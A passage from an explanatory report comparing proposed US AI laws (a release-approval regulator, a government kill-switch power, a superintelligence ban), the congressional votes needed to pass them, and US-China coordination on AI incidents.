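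| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | No advanced model is released without approval |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence | It can order a temporary slowdown or a shutdown |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, then a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on other advanced AI until the department sets safeguards |

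The MONITOR Act and the AI Kill Switch Act differ mainly in what happens when officials are divided or slow. A model stays unreleased under the first but keeps running under the second.

Any of these bills would also have to overcome a default, since the present arrangements continue unless a new law passes. A bill normally needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a president's veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). From January, Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to pass it. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House. Wiblin thinks Democrats could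 probably win over the four senators, but that overriding a veto would be hard without weakening the bill.

A US law would also leave other countries free to decide for themselves. Bostrom and colleagues warn that when each nation follows its own laws, the one with the most favorable view of a project is the most likely to allow it. Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips from China, so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead, while seeking cooperation on safety. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The two governments could use it to warn each other about accidents in their laboratories, but it would give neither a say in which AI systems the other trains.
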